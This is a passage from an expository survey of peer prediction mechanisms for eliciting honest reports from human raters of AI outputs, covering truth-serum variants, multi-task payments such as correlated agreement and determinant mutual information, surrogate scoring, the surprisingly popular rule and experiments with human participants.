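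Anna doesn't need to know what Ben found, because honesty is better in both columns. If she found a flaw, she expects 0.73 for reporting it and 0.52 for hiding it. If she found nothing, she expects 0.85 for saying so and 0.79 for inventing a flaw. The developer also scores Anna's own forecast against Carla's report. Her total is always between 0 and 2, so she never owes money and the developer knows the maximum cost in advance.

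The proof covers any group of three or more if the raters share a prior and there are only two signals. Uninformative equilibria remain. If everyone reports "none" and forecasts that nobody will report a flaw, each rater gets the maximum score of 2, while honest raters average 1.67. For groups of at least four, Witkowski and Parkes suggest a fixed budget. The developer randomly excludes one rater from the scoring and gives her whatever part of the budget the others don't earn. As with Miller and colleagues' balanced budget, average pay is then the same whatever the raters do.

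### Why the report alone is not enough

Forecasts take time, so a developer would prefer to ask only for the report. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, proved that no such "minimal" mechanism is truthful for one question when the prior is unknown and unrestricted. They first show that only payments that depend on one peer's report need to be considered, and the drug example then shows where those payments fail.

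Take any rule that pays Anna according to her report and Ben's. Let $a$ be the extra amount she gets for reporting "flaw" instead of "none" when Ben reports a flaw, and let $b$ be the extra amount when he doesn't. If she expects a flaw report from Ben with probability $p$, she gains by reporting a flaw when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > 0$$

The left side is a straight line in $p$, so it changes sign at most once. The rule therefore has a fixed cut-off, and Anna should report a flaw only if her expectation is above it. The cut-off is 0.5 for output agreement and 0.30 for the scores that Miller and colleagues would compute from the known prior in the drug example.

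In that example, the cut-off must lie between a rater's two possible expectations, 0.15 and 0.48. If a much worse language model gave flawed answers 80% of the time, and raters found a flaw in 90% of the flawed answers and 30% of the sound ones, the two expectations would be 0.85 and 0.52, and the cut-off would have to lie between them. No cut-off suits both cases, and a developer that doesn't know the prior can't tell which case it faces.

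The extra forecast gives the developer a cut-off. In the robust truth serum, this is Ben's forecast, which rises when flaws are common and falls when they are rare. But every rater has to estimate a probability for other people's behaviour as well as judge the answer. If raters choose among five options instead of two, each has to state four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the rest.

More possible answers also create a theoretical problem. Radanovic and Faltings prove that with three or more answers, even a report and a forecast are not enough if the mechanism scores them separately and raters' beliefs can take any form. They solve this with an assumption they call *self-predicting*, under which a peer is most likely to report a given finding when the rater has made that finding herself. Their mechanism pays a rater only if her report matches her peer's, and it divides the payment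 by the probability the peer forecast for that report. In the drug example, a peer who found a flaw forecasts 0.48, so a match on "flaw" pays \$2.08 for each dollar at stake. A match on "none" pays \$1.17. A rater who found a flaw expects \$1.00 for reporting it and 61 cents for hiding it.

The self-predicting assumption could fail on a form with the options "none", "minor" and "serious". If serious errors usually come with an obvious typo, a rater who found a serious error may be more confident that her peer will report "minor" than a rater who found only a typo is. The payments can also become very large. A rater earns \$100 for matching her peer on an answer that the peer forecast at 1%.

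A developer that uses a minimal mechanism can still get mostly honest reports if it has many raters for the same question. The mechanism in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) pays raters for matching reports, at rates based on a guess about how common each answer is. If the guess for "flaw" is too low, a match on it pays so well that everyone reports a flaw, and if it is too high, everyone reports none. The mechanism tries different guesses on successive groups of raters and gradually favours the guesses that produce the most disagreement, because a bad guess leads everyone to give the same answer. Three raters would be too few for it to learn which guesses work. The expected number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of raters, and no minimal mechanism with such limited knowledge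 can improve on that rate.

### Raters who don't share a prior

The robust truth serum relies on Anna and Ben drawing the same conclusions from the same evidence. Witkowski and Parkes removed this assumption in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012) by asking each rater for two forecasts of a peer's finding, one before she sees the item and one after.

The developer needs the first forecast because the second is ambiguous on its own. Suppose a rater has read the drug answer and forecasts a 15% chance that her peer will find a flaw. She may have expected 20% of answers to be flawed and found nothing wrong with this one, or expected only 1.2% and found a flaw. Before reading, she would have forecast 22% in the first case and 11% in the second. The developer therefore records a flaw if the forecast rose and none if it fell.

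It then infers the peer's finding in the same way and scores both forecasts against that finding. A rater's own inferred finding affects only other people's payments, so she has no reason to distort it. Raters can hold entirely different priors and don't need to know anything about one another's.

The mechanism allows raters to disagree about how often answers are wrong, but each rater must still believe that finding a flaw makes it more likely that her peer will find one. The pharmacist who spots the obscure drug interaction doesn't believe this, because she expects her peer to miss it. Before reading the answer, she might, like everyone else, forecast a 22% chance that her peer will find a flaw. Afterwards she sees nothing in it that a layperson would notice and lowers her forecast to 10%, so the developer records "no flaw".

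Witkowski and Parkes also offer a version that replaces the second forecast with a plain report. The developer combines the two responses into

$$q = (1-2\delta)\,y + 2\delta x$$

where $y$ is the forecast before reading and $x$ is 1 for "flaw" and 0 for "none". It scores $q$ against the peer's report with the quadratic rule. With $\delta = 0.2$ and a first forecast of 0.22, reporting a flaw gives 0.53 and reporting none gives 0.13, which are close to the 0.48 and 0.15 that raters in the drug example would believe. The developer has to choose $\delta$ no larger than the gap between those two beliefs, for every rater. If it sets $\delta$ too high, a rater may do better to tick the same box every time and adjust her forecast to compensate. So the developer doesn't need to know anyone's prior, but it does need a lower bound on how much a finding changes each rater's mind.

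This design requires asking for a forecast before the rater forms an opinion. That is impossible in an opinion poll, where people arrive with their opinions, but a developer can do it because it decides when a rater sees an output. To make the questions easier, Witkowski and Parkes propose replacing probabilities with a scale from 0 to 10.

Witkowski and Parkes also suggest a way to drop the forecast for comparisons. Before a rater sees the two items she must compare, she should expect each to win with probability 0.5, so the developer already knows the forecast it would have asked for. They present this as a direction for future work and do not prove it, but it fits the cut-off argument. If a rater starts at 0.5 and her own judgement moves her expectation towards the item she prefers, a fixed cut-off at 0.5 works. The cut-off fails if she thinks most raters will be misled by the smoother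 text.

### Paying a rater for what her report teaches others

The mechanism in Zhang and Chen's *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (2014) again assumes a common prior but allows any number of possible signals. Miller and colleagues needed to know the prior to calculate what an honest rater with a given signal would expect, whereas Zhang and Chen have the raters do this calculation.

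The mechanism has two rounds. In the first, Anna, Ben and Carla each report what they found. In the second, Ben sees Anna's report and forecasts Carla's. Ben earns the score of his forecast, and Anna earns the same score because her report informed it. The roles then rotate, so each rater makes one forecast and informs one other rater's forecast.

If Anna reports a flaw she found, Ben combines her report with his own finding and forecasts 0.65 or 0.32, depending on what he found. If she hides it, he forecasts 0.32 or 0.12, which is too low in both cases. Under the quadratic rule, Anna's expected score is 0.78 if she reports the flaw and 0.70 if she hides it. If she found nothing, her expected score is 0.88 if she says so and 0.83 if she invents a flaw. Her report has to change Ben's forecast in at least some cases, a condition that Zhang and Chen call *second-order stochastic relevance*.

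This is demanding for Ben, who has to update correctly on two pieces of evidence and trust that Anna was honest. If he ignores her report, she has no reason to be careful with it. The forecasts also become unwieldy in larger groups, because each one covers every combination of reports from the remaining raters, or 16 combinations with six raters and two possible answers. A version without the second round asks for a separate forecast for each report that Ben might have seen.

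In *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, the undergraduate thesis that introduced the mechanism, Zhang (2013) considers the case where the developer doesn't know how much checking costs each rater. He proves that no mechanism can then guarantee both that nobody loses money and that everyone reports honestly. He proposes an auction in which raters bid for the work and at least one of them gets none.

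Zhang and Chen also prove that every mechanism needs stochastic relevance, even if the developer knows the prior. This matters most for very rare knowledge. A pharmacist who finds a flaw that nobody else in the group could find may have learned nothing about what the others will report. If so, no payment based on their reports can make disclosing the flaw more profitable than staying silent.

### Choice matching and Bayesian markets

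Two later proposals are meant to make the rater's task easier to explain. The first, *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019), proposes paying each rater partly for her own performance on an additional task and partly for the performance of raters who gave the same answer. If the additional task is to forecast other people's answers, a rater's score is her own forecast score plus the average forecast score of the raters who gave the same answer.

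In the drug example, a rater who found a flaw thinks 48% is a better forecast than 15%, so she wants to be grouped with the people who forecast 48%. Under the quadratic rule, she expects an average score of 0.75 in the "flaw" group and 0.64 in the "none" group. This argument doesn't depend on exactly how raters form their beliefs. The Tinbergen Institute's *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2017), the abstract of a talk by co-author Benjamin Tereick, states the condition that people with the same truthful answer have sufficiently similar beliefs.

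The pharmacist fails this condition too. She forecasts 10%, so she expects the "none" group to do better and has an incentive to join it. Small groups are also a problem, because if Anna is the only one of three raters to report a flaw, there is nobody to match her with.

Aurélien Baillon's *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (2017) replaces the forecast with a trade, for yes-or-no questions. Raters who answer yes may buy an asset whose value is the share of people who answer yes, and those who answer no may sell it. Suppose the question is whether the drug answer has a flaw, the asset pays \$1 times the share of "yes" answers, and the price is 30 cents. A rater who found a flaw expects the asset to be worth 48 cents, so she wants to buy. Answering no would only let her sell at an expected loss or stay out. A rater who found nothing expects it to be worth 15 cents, so he wants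 to sell.

A trade also requires willing buyers and sellers. Without this rule, a rater who found nothing could answer yes, hoping that a very low price, such as 5 cents, would let her buy the asset for less than she thinks it is worth. No honest seller would accept that price, so no trade takes place. The developer needs neither a prior nor numerical forecasts, but it learns which raters are willing to trade at a given price, which is a rough substitute for a forecast. The raters must still share a prior, and the incentive can be small. If the price is equally likely to be anything from zero to \$1, it falls between 15 and 48 cents only a third of the time, and an honest rater's expected gain is less than 6 cents.

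### The surprisingly popular answer

After collecting honest reports, a developer still has to combine them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the report and forecast from the truth serum to select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose that the flaws in the drug answers are harder to spot, so that only 40% of raters find a real one. As before, 20% of answers are flawed and 10% of raters find a flaw in a sound answer. A rater who found a flaw now expects 25% of the others to report one, and a rater who found none expects 14%. In a large group of honest raters, the results are:

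| | Share reporting a flaw | Average forecast | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is flawed | 40% | 19% | none | flaw |
| Answer is sound | 10% | 15% | none | none |

The majority is wrong about every flawed answer, but the surprisingly popular rule gives the right verdict on both flawed and sound answers. Every rater knows that 40% of raters will report a flaw if the answer is flawed and 10% will if it is sound. She doesn't know which it is, so her forecast is between the two. The actual share is either 40% or 10%, so the answer is flawed if the share is above the average forecast and sound if it is below.

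Giving more weight to confident raters would make things worse here. Raters who found a flaw put the probability that the answer is flawed at only 50%, because false alarms are common, while those who found none are 86% sure that it is sound. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, under assumptions that make their own rule correct, the most popular answer and the most confidently held one can both be wrong.

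A geography question shows the same pattern with real people. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people believe it is Philadelphia. PsyPost reports that when people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, almost everyone expected others to answer "yes", but significantly fewer did, so "no" was surprisingly popular. People who know the right answer often also know that "yes" is a common mistake. Seung, a co-author, points out that the method doesn't require identifying the experts in advance.

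The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and estimates of art prices. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. These are relative reductions, so the rule still made about 79 errors for every 100 made by a majority vote. The improvement is useful but much smaller than in the drug example, where everyone knows the prior and forecasts perfectly.

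Later tests gave mixed but mostly favourable results. Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied the rule to football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The rule did slightly better than other methods when applied to the judgements of people who scored well on a test of expertise. Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to rankings and found that even a little forecast information helped it outperform conventional voting rules.

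For a developer with few raters per output, group size may matter more than any of this. In the 40% example, the rule picks "flaw" whenever more than 16% of raters report one. With 19 honest raters, that takes four reports, and the rule misjudges about 10% of answers, compared with about 16% for a majority vote. With three raters, a single report is enough, and 27% of sound answers will receive at least one by mistake. The rule then misjudges about 26% of answers, compared with 15% for a majority vote.

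## 2013 to 2025: using many similar tasks in place of the prior

A rater usually judges a batch of outputs, and the reports on a large batch show how often raters find flaws. Single-question mechanisms have to get that frequency from a known prior or from forecasts. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, showed how to get it from the reports alone. They were thinking of peer grading in large online courses, where each student grades only a few assignments and a mechanism may receive few reports about any one of them.

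### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Suppose Anna and Ben both judge one drug answer. Anna also judges a second answer that Ben hasn't seen, and Ben a third that Anna hasn't seen. The developer pays Anna

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{Anna and Ben agree on the shared answer}] \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\text{Anna's report on the second} = \text{Ben's report on the third}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The second and third answers have nothing to do with each other, so the reports on them match only by chance. Subtracting that match removes the part of the agreement that Anna and Ben would reach without reading anything.

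In the drug-interaction example, honest raters match on a shared answer 77.2% of the time and on unrelated answers $0.22^2 + 0.78^2 = 65.7\%$ of the time. An honest rater therefore averages 0.115 per answer. If everyone always reports "no flaw", the reports always match on both shared and unrelated answers, so everyone gets zero. A rater who tosses a coin also averages zero.

A rater who found a flaw now gains by saying so. The developer uses each of her reports once in the agreement term and once in the penalty for some other answer. She expects a peer to report a flaw in this answer with probability 0.482, and in an unrelated one with probability 0.22, so the report contributes

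$$\text{report the flaw:}\quad 0.482 - 0.220 \approx +0.26 \qquad\qquad \text{hide it:}\quad 0.518 - 0.780 \approx -0.26$$

A rater who found nothing expects +0.07 for saying so and −0.07 for inventing a flaw.

Minimal payments for a single question have a fixed cut-off, but here the cut-off is the rate at which peers report flaws in general, 0.22 in this example. With the much worse language model from the discussion of single questions, whose answers were flawed 80% of the time, the cut-off rises to 0.78. That still lies between raters' two expectations of a peer reporting a flaw, which would then be 0.85 for those who saw a flaw and 0.52 for those who didn't. Because the cut-off adjusts in this way, the developer doesn't need to know which model produced the answers.

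The lowest possible payment is −1, so adding 1 ensures that no rater owes money. If a check takes 50 cents' worth of a rater's time, the developer has to multiply the payments by about \$4.34 to make up for it. An honest rater then averages \$4.84 per answer, compared with \$10.40 under the simplest version of Miller and colleagues' scheme. The developer can make pay depend less on luck by averaging the penalty over many pairs of unrelated answers.

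Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more than checking carefully and reporting honestly, provided that raters treat all the answers alike and each rater is right more often than not. Raters can differ in ability, and the developer doesn't need to know their abilities. Everyone answering blindly remains an equilibrium, because a rater gains nothing by checking when nobody else does. Mixing in a few trusted raters who always check, such as teaching assistants, removes this equilibrium, even if the developer can't identify them. However, if 5% of peers are trusted and the others answer blindly, checking earns only 0.006 per answer on average. The developer would have to multiply its payments by 20 to cover the same effort.

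The pharmacist who finds an obscure interaction still scores higher by hiding it. She expects only 10% of her peers to report a flaw, so an honest report contributes −0.12 and a false one +0.12. The cut-off of 0.22 is lower, though, than the 0.30 under Miller and colleagues' scores and the 0.5 under output agreement.

### Forms with more than two answers

Suppose the developer replaces "flaw" with two options, "minor" and "serious". Half of the flawed answers contain a minor error and half a serious one. A rater classifies an error correctly with probability 0.5, mistakes it for the other kind with probability 0.2, and misses it with probability 0.3. In a sound answer, she wrongly sees an error of each kind with probability 0.05.

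Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse such cases by comparing how often two findings occur together with how often they would if raters' findings were unrelated:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(\text{Anna finds } i \text{ and Ben finds } j) - P(\text{Anna finds } i)\,P(\text{Ben finds } j)$$

In this example the values are:

| | Ben finds none | Ben finds a minor flaw | Ben finds a serious flaw |
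|---|---|---|---|
| Anna finds none | +0.058 | −0.029 | −0.029 |
| Anna finds a minor flaw | −0.029 | +0.019 | +0.010 |
| Anna finds a serious flaw | −0.029 | +0.010 | +0.019 |

If the developer pays only for exact matches, honest raters earn an average of 0.095, the sum of the diagonal. They would earn more by agreeing to call every flaw "minor", which turns the two entries of +0.010 into matches and raises the average to 0.115. Shnayder and colleagues prove that honesty by all raters is guaranteed to pay best only if each finding makes every *different* finding by a peer less likely than usual. That condition fails here because when one rater finds a minor flaw, the probability that her peer finds a serious one rises from 0.11 to 0.20.

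They checked this condition against 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Two graders who disagree usually choose neighbouring grades, and raters who score outputs on a scale from 1 to 5 probably do the same.

Their solution is the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which pays for any pair of reports that tend to occur together, whether or not they are the same. It uses a table $S$ with $S(i,j)=1$ where $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, and pays

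$$S(\text{reports on the shared answer}) - S(\text{reports on two unrelated answers})$$

If Anna reports $F_i$ when she finds $i$, and Ben reports $G_j$ when he finds $j$, each expects a score of $\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\,S(F_i,G_j)$. When both are honest, this sum includes every positive entry of $\Delta$ and none of the negative ones. No other strategy can do better, because each entry is either counted in full or left out. A rater who always gives the same report expects a score of zero, because each row and column of $\Delta$ sums to zero.

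Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. When everyone is honest, raters earn at least as much as under any other joint strategy, and strictly more than under any in which someone reports without looking. But a dishonest strategy that still uses the signals may tie with honesty. On the three-option form, honest raters average 0.115, and so do raters who call every flaw "minor". The table has identical rows for "minor" and "serious", so raters earn nothing extra for distinguishing a typo from a dangerous dose.

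*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the general condition: correlated agreement makes honesty strictly the best reply to an honest peer if no two rows and no two columns of the table are identical. Many five-point scales satisfy this condition, because a grade of 1 tends to go with 1 or 2, a grade of 2 with 1, 2 or 3, and so on. In the online courses, about half the questions met the condition.

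A more elaborate table of scores wouldn't help with the three-option form. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some priors, including this one, no table makes honesty better than every other joint strategy except relabelling the answers, even if the developer knows the prior exactly.

With two options, the developer needs to know only that when one rater finds a flaw, another is more likely to find it too. With more options, it needs the sign of every entry in $\Delta$, which it can estimate from the reports. It splits the answers into two halves and scores each half using the signs estimated from the other, so that no report affects the table of signs used to score it. Raters can't profit by distorting the table, because even if they could choose it freely, they would earn the most with the true signs and honest reports.

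Estimating the signs takes a large batch of answers. With $n$ options, a batch size proportional to $n^3\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ is enough to ensure with probability $1-\delta$ that no strategy pays more than $\epsilon$ above what honesty pays. Doubling the number of options multiplies this batch size by eight.

Correlated agreement also requires weaker assumptions about raters' beliefs than earlier mechanisms did. Raters don't have to know the prior, or even agree on it, as long as they trust that the developer has the signs right. Their abilities can differ if the signs are the same for every pair of raters. Recent designs still combine a reward with a penalty. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts this approach to federated learning, where separate participants train a shared model.

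### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck generalise the idea by paying each rater according to the *mutual information* between her reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one set of reports helps to predict another. Claude Shannon's version is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ run over the two raters' possible reports. It is zero if the reports are unrelated. Replacing the logarithmic formula with $\sum_{x,y}|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)|$ gives another valid measure, which in the two-option drug example equals 0.230, twice Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

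A rater's strategy only processes the information she has, so it cannot add any. If an honest rater in the drug example starts hiding half the flaws she finds, the Shannon measure falls from 0.050 to 0.021, and her peer's pay falls by the same amount. Honesty therefore gives her the highest expected payment whatever the others do, which Kong and Schoenebeck call *dominant truthfulness*. This is stronger than an equilibrium, in which honesty only has to be the best reply to other honest raters. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism requires two options and positively correlated signals, whereas the mutual-information payment allows any pattern of dependence between signals.

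One weakness is that a rater who consistently writes "flaw" when she found none, and "none" when she found a flaw, gets full pay even if all her peers are honest, because her reports predict theirs as well as honest reports would. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, she would average −0.115.

Another weakness is that the developer has to estimate the probabilities from reports, and Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee assumes an unlimited number of questions. In a small batch, unrelated reports look related by chance. Two raters who answer 20 questions by tossing coins will appear to share about 0.025 of Shannon information on average, half of what honest raters really share.

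In 2020 Kong proposed a measure that avoids this problem, the *determinant mutual information*. With two options it is the absolute value of

$$\det U = P(\text{both report a flaw})\,P(\text{neither does}) - P(\text{only Anna does})\,P(\text{only Ben does})$$

where $U$ is the two-by-two table of joint probabilities. In the drug example this is $0.106 \times 0.666 - 0.114^2 = 0.0576$, exactly half of Dasgupta and Ghosh's 0.115. The two always have this ratio for honest raters when there are two options and positively correlated signals.

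A rater's strategy multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Hiding half of the flaws multiplies it by 0.5, and always giving the same report multiplies it by zero. To calculate a payment, the developer counts each combination of reports in two batches and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. If each batch has at least as many answers as there are options, the product is on average proportional to the square of the true determinant. Two options therefore require at least four shared answers in total.

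The measures treat the three-option form differently. Each row of this table has its own scale, so only the comparison within a row matters:

| Measure | Everyone is honest | Everyone calls every flaw "minor" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches minus chance matches | 0.095 | 0.115 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Shannon information | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Determinant | 0.00026 | 0 |

The determinant is the only method under which raters who merge the two kinds of flaw lose all their pay. But 0.00026 is a small number to estimate from noisy counts, so payments for an ordinary-sized batch would depend heavily on luck. A developer that mainly wants to know whether an answer is flawed would do better with correlated agreement on a two-option form.

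### Swapped answers

With all these payments, as with the truth serum, raters who all swap "flaw" and "none" can earn the same as they would by answering honestly. Kong and Schoenebeck's impossibility proof shows that for any relabelling of the answers, there is some prior under which the relabelling pays at least as much as honesty.

The drug example shows why. Raters who swap their answers there report a flaw 78% of the time. Honest raters judging the much worse language model, with 80% of its answers flawed, a 90% detection rate and 30% false alarms, produce exactly the same pattern of reports. A developer that doesn't know the prior must therefore pay the same in both cases. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping for both models, then

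$$\text{honest, better model} > \text{swapped, better model} = \text{honest, worse model} > \text{swapped, worse model} = \text{honest, better model}$$

and the first quantity would be greater than itself.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, if a few raters always reported honestly, the others would earn less by all swapping the two labels than by all reporting honestly. The possibility of a swap matters more for estimation than for payment, because a developer who infers raters' accuracy from their reports alone will always find two solutions, one the mirror image of the other.

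### Estimating how often peers are wrong

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) resolves this ambiguity with a single bit of information about the prior, namely whether more or less than half of the answers are flawed. Each rater reports the probability that an answer is flawed. Ideally, the developer would pay raters using a proper scoring rule applied to the truth, but the developer sees only other raters' reports. The mechanism therefore treats a random peer's report as a faulty measurement of the truth and corrects for the faults.

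Suppose that peers miss a flaw with probability $e_1$ and raise a false alarm with probability $e_0$. Let $S_1$ be the score that a rater's forecast would earn if the answer were known to be flawed, and $S_0$ the score if it were known to be sound. The developer wants payments that average $S_1$ over flawed answers and $S_0$ over sound ones, and solving these two equations gives

$$\text{peer reports a flaw:}\;\; \frac{(1-e_0)S_1 - e_1S_0}{1-e_0-e_1} \qquad\quad \text{peer reports none:}\;\; \frac{(1-e_1)S_0 - e_0S_1}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

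In the drug example, $e_1=0.3$ and $e_0=0.1$, so a rater is paid $1.5\,S_1 - 0.5\,S_0$ when her peer reports a flaw. A rater who found a flaw believes that the answer is flawed with probability 0.64. Under the quadratic rule, she expects 0.77 for reporting that probability, the same as if the developer knew the truth.

The error rates also have to be estimated from the reports. In a large set of answers, honest raters report a flaw 22% of the time, two raters both report one in 10.6% of cases, and three raters all do in 6.9%. These figures leave two solutions for the three unknowns, which are the share of answers that are flawed and the rates at which raters report flaws in flawed and in sound answers. In the first solution, 20% of answers are flawed, and raters report a flaw in 70% of those and in 10% of the sound ones. In the second, 80% are flawed, and raters report a flaw in 10% of those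 and in 70% of the sound ones. A developer that knows most answers are sound can rule out the second solution.

Given enough answers and raters, honesty is again the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports carry some information. If the reports carry none, the denominator is zero and the correction is impossible. In tests on 14 sets of forecasts by real people, the method assessed the forecasters' accuracy without using the outcomes, and did so better than other peer prediction methods.

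The score also measures how accurate a rater is, whereas a mutual-information payment measures only how closely her reports relate to a peer's. This helps in deciding whose judgements to trust when training a reward model. But the method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the truth, and that a rater is equally accurate on all flawed answers. The obscure drug interaction violates the second assumption, because the pharmacist expects 10% of her peers to report a flaw, the same rate as for a sound answer. The corrected score then averages $S_0$, so she does best to state a probability of zero for a flaw she knows is there.

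### What the tasks must have in common

All of these mechanisms require the tasks to be alike before anyone looks at them. Suppose half of a batch is drug answers and half is outputs from a weak model, in which raters report flaws 90% of the time. The overall rate of flaw reports is then 56%. A rater who finds a flaw in a drug answer expects her peer to report one with probability 48%, which is below the overall rate, so she gains by hiding the flaw. The developer can avoid this by taking the penalty answers from the same category as the shared answer, but finer categories leave fewer answers in each. Comparisons between outputs fit this assumption even less well, because the odds differ from pair to pair.

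Raters must also use the same strategy on every task. Suppose they all see the answers in the same order and report "flaw" for the first half and "none" for the second. Their reports then match on every shared answer but on only half of the unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.5 per answer, more than four times what honest raters earn.

Shnayder and colleagues show that shuffling the answers separately for each rater solves this problem. A rater can still be careful with some answers and careless with others, but her expected pay is the same as if she had applied the average of her strategies to every answer. Shuffling doesn't help if raters coordinate on something visible in the answer itself, such as its length.

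### When only a threshold matters

The guarantees described so far concern average payments. If a rater earns a bonus only when her score passes a threshold, the strategy with the highest average score may not give her the best chance of passing it.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, a rater's score for one shared answer is 1, 0 or −1. If the developer pays a bonus only for a score of 1, an honest rater in the drug example gets it 26.5% of the time. If she also invents a flaw in 30% of the answers where she found none, her average score drops from 0.115 to 0.081, but her chance of the bonus rises to 28.8%. The invented flaws make her reports more varied, so they match her peer's reports on unrelated answers less often. She avoids the penalty for those matches often enough to make up for agreeing less on the shared answer.

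Zhang and colleagues' *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* addresses this problem with a stronger requirement. A mechanism is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, when the others are honest, every possible amount $t$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{payment} \ge t \mid \text{honest}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{payment} \ge t \mid \text{any other strategy})$$

An honest rater then has the best chance of reaching any threshold the developer sets. Chen and colleagues explain that this guarantee also holds for raters who dislike risk.

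A lottery can meet the requirement. The developer can turn scores of 1, 0 and −1 into a 100%, 50% and 0% chance of a fixed prize. A rater then wins the prize 55.8% of the time by answering honestly, 54.0% by inventing flaws as above, and 50% by always answering "none". With only two outcomes, a higher average also means a better chance of winning. The developer can run many such lotteries if each uses a separate group of answers. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang's team also divides the tasks into groups to achieve stochastic dominance for forms with a fixed set of options.

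Chen and colleagues add that the stronger incentive can greatly reduce accuracy, or how well payments reflect the quality of a rater's reports. For example, suppose a careful rater and a lazy one who always answers "none" each receive 100 scores, based on separate groups of answers and honest peers. The careful rater has the higher total about 90% of the time. If the developer converts every score into a lottery, she wins more prizes than the lazy rater only about 77% of the time.

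If a developer tried to keep both advantages by paying raters through the lottery and using the original scores to decide whom to rehire, raters would again have a reason to aim for a high score instead of answering honestly, because rehiring rewards them for clearing a threshold.

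## 2011 to 2022: tests with people and the case against these payments

The guarantees behind peer prediction assume that raters work out which report pays best and then give it. Few people could do this for a truth serum score, and Prelec suggested assuring respondents that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the payment. Most experimenters followed his advice, so their results mix the effect of the payment with the effect of the assurance. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, calls the assurance the "intimidation method" and concludes that researchers have tested it much better than the truth serum.

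### Telling people that honesty pays

In *Designing incentives for inexpert human raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) hired workers in an online labor market to analyze content, work that resembles that of a developer's raters, and compared social and financial incentives. Workers who read a description of the truth serum were more accurate than workers paid by a proper scoring rule, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. The most effective treatments combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. Workers in those groups may have done better because of the money, the assurance or the extra thought.

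John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about ten questionable research practices. One randomly chosen group received a link to Prelec's paper and a statement that the truth serum rewards truthful answers, with the payments going to charity. This group admitted to slightly more misconduct than the group without the incentive. The admissions couldn't be checked, but people seldom confess to misconduct they haven't committed. The truth serum's scoring probably caused little of the increase, because it makes honesty the best reply only if the others are honest. Respondents also had to estimate how many of their guilty colleagues would admit to misconduct, which presupposes that some would lie.

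Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognized from a list of historical figures, authors, characters and technical terms, and included invented items to catch false answers. People who received the assurance and truth serum payments claimed to recognize fewer items than people on a flat fee, and were better at rejecting the invented ones. In some of the five experiments, participants also earned a small amount for every item they claimed to know. Those on a flat fee then claimed many more invented items, but the assurance removed almost all of this exaggeration. In another experiment, people giving away real earnings donated 44%. People asked only what they would donate said 77%, while those asked the same question with the assurance said 47%.

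The assurance was less effective in an earlier study by Barrage and Lee (2010), in which students voted on whether to donate to a public good. The donation received 40% of the vote when it was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical and students were given the assurance. Warning students that people exaggerate their generosity worked as well as the assurance.

The experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017) shows most clearly that the assurance can reduce lying independently of the payment. Online participants tossed coins and rolled dice in private and reported the results, earning more for heads and for high numbers. Some of them read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top third of scorers would get a 50-cent bonus. These participants exaggerated less, and showing them their scores after each report made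 little further difference.

The truth serum cannot reward honesty about coin tosses. A person's own toss tells her nothing about anyone else's coin, so she expects the same share of heads reports whether she tossed heads or tails. Stochastic relevance therefore fails, and her expected score for each report does not depend on her toss. The bonus for the top third also means that a higher expected score need not bring higher expected pay. The participants became more honest either because they believed the statement or because it reminded them that someone was judging their honesty.

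Later results were weaker. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that answers about health, well-being and knowledge of languages did not differ between the truth serum with the assurance and a flat fee. When they preselected an answer on the form, the assurance slightly reduced the number of people who left it selected. Schoenegger (2023) found that the assurance changed responses to four of seven philosophical questions, but a preregistered follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), using different questions, found no effect. These studies had no correct answers to compare the responses with, so a change in responses doesn't show that people answered more honestly.

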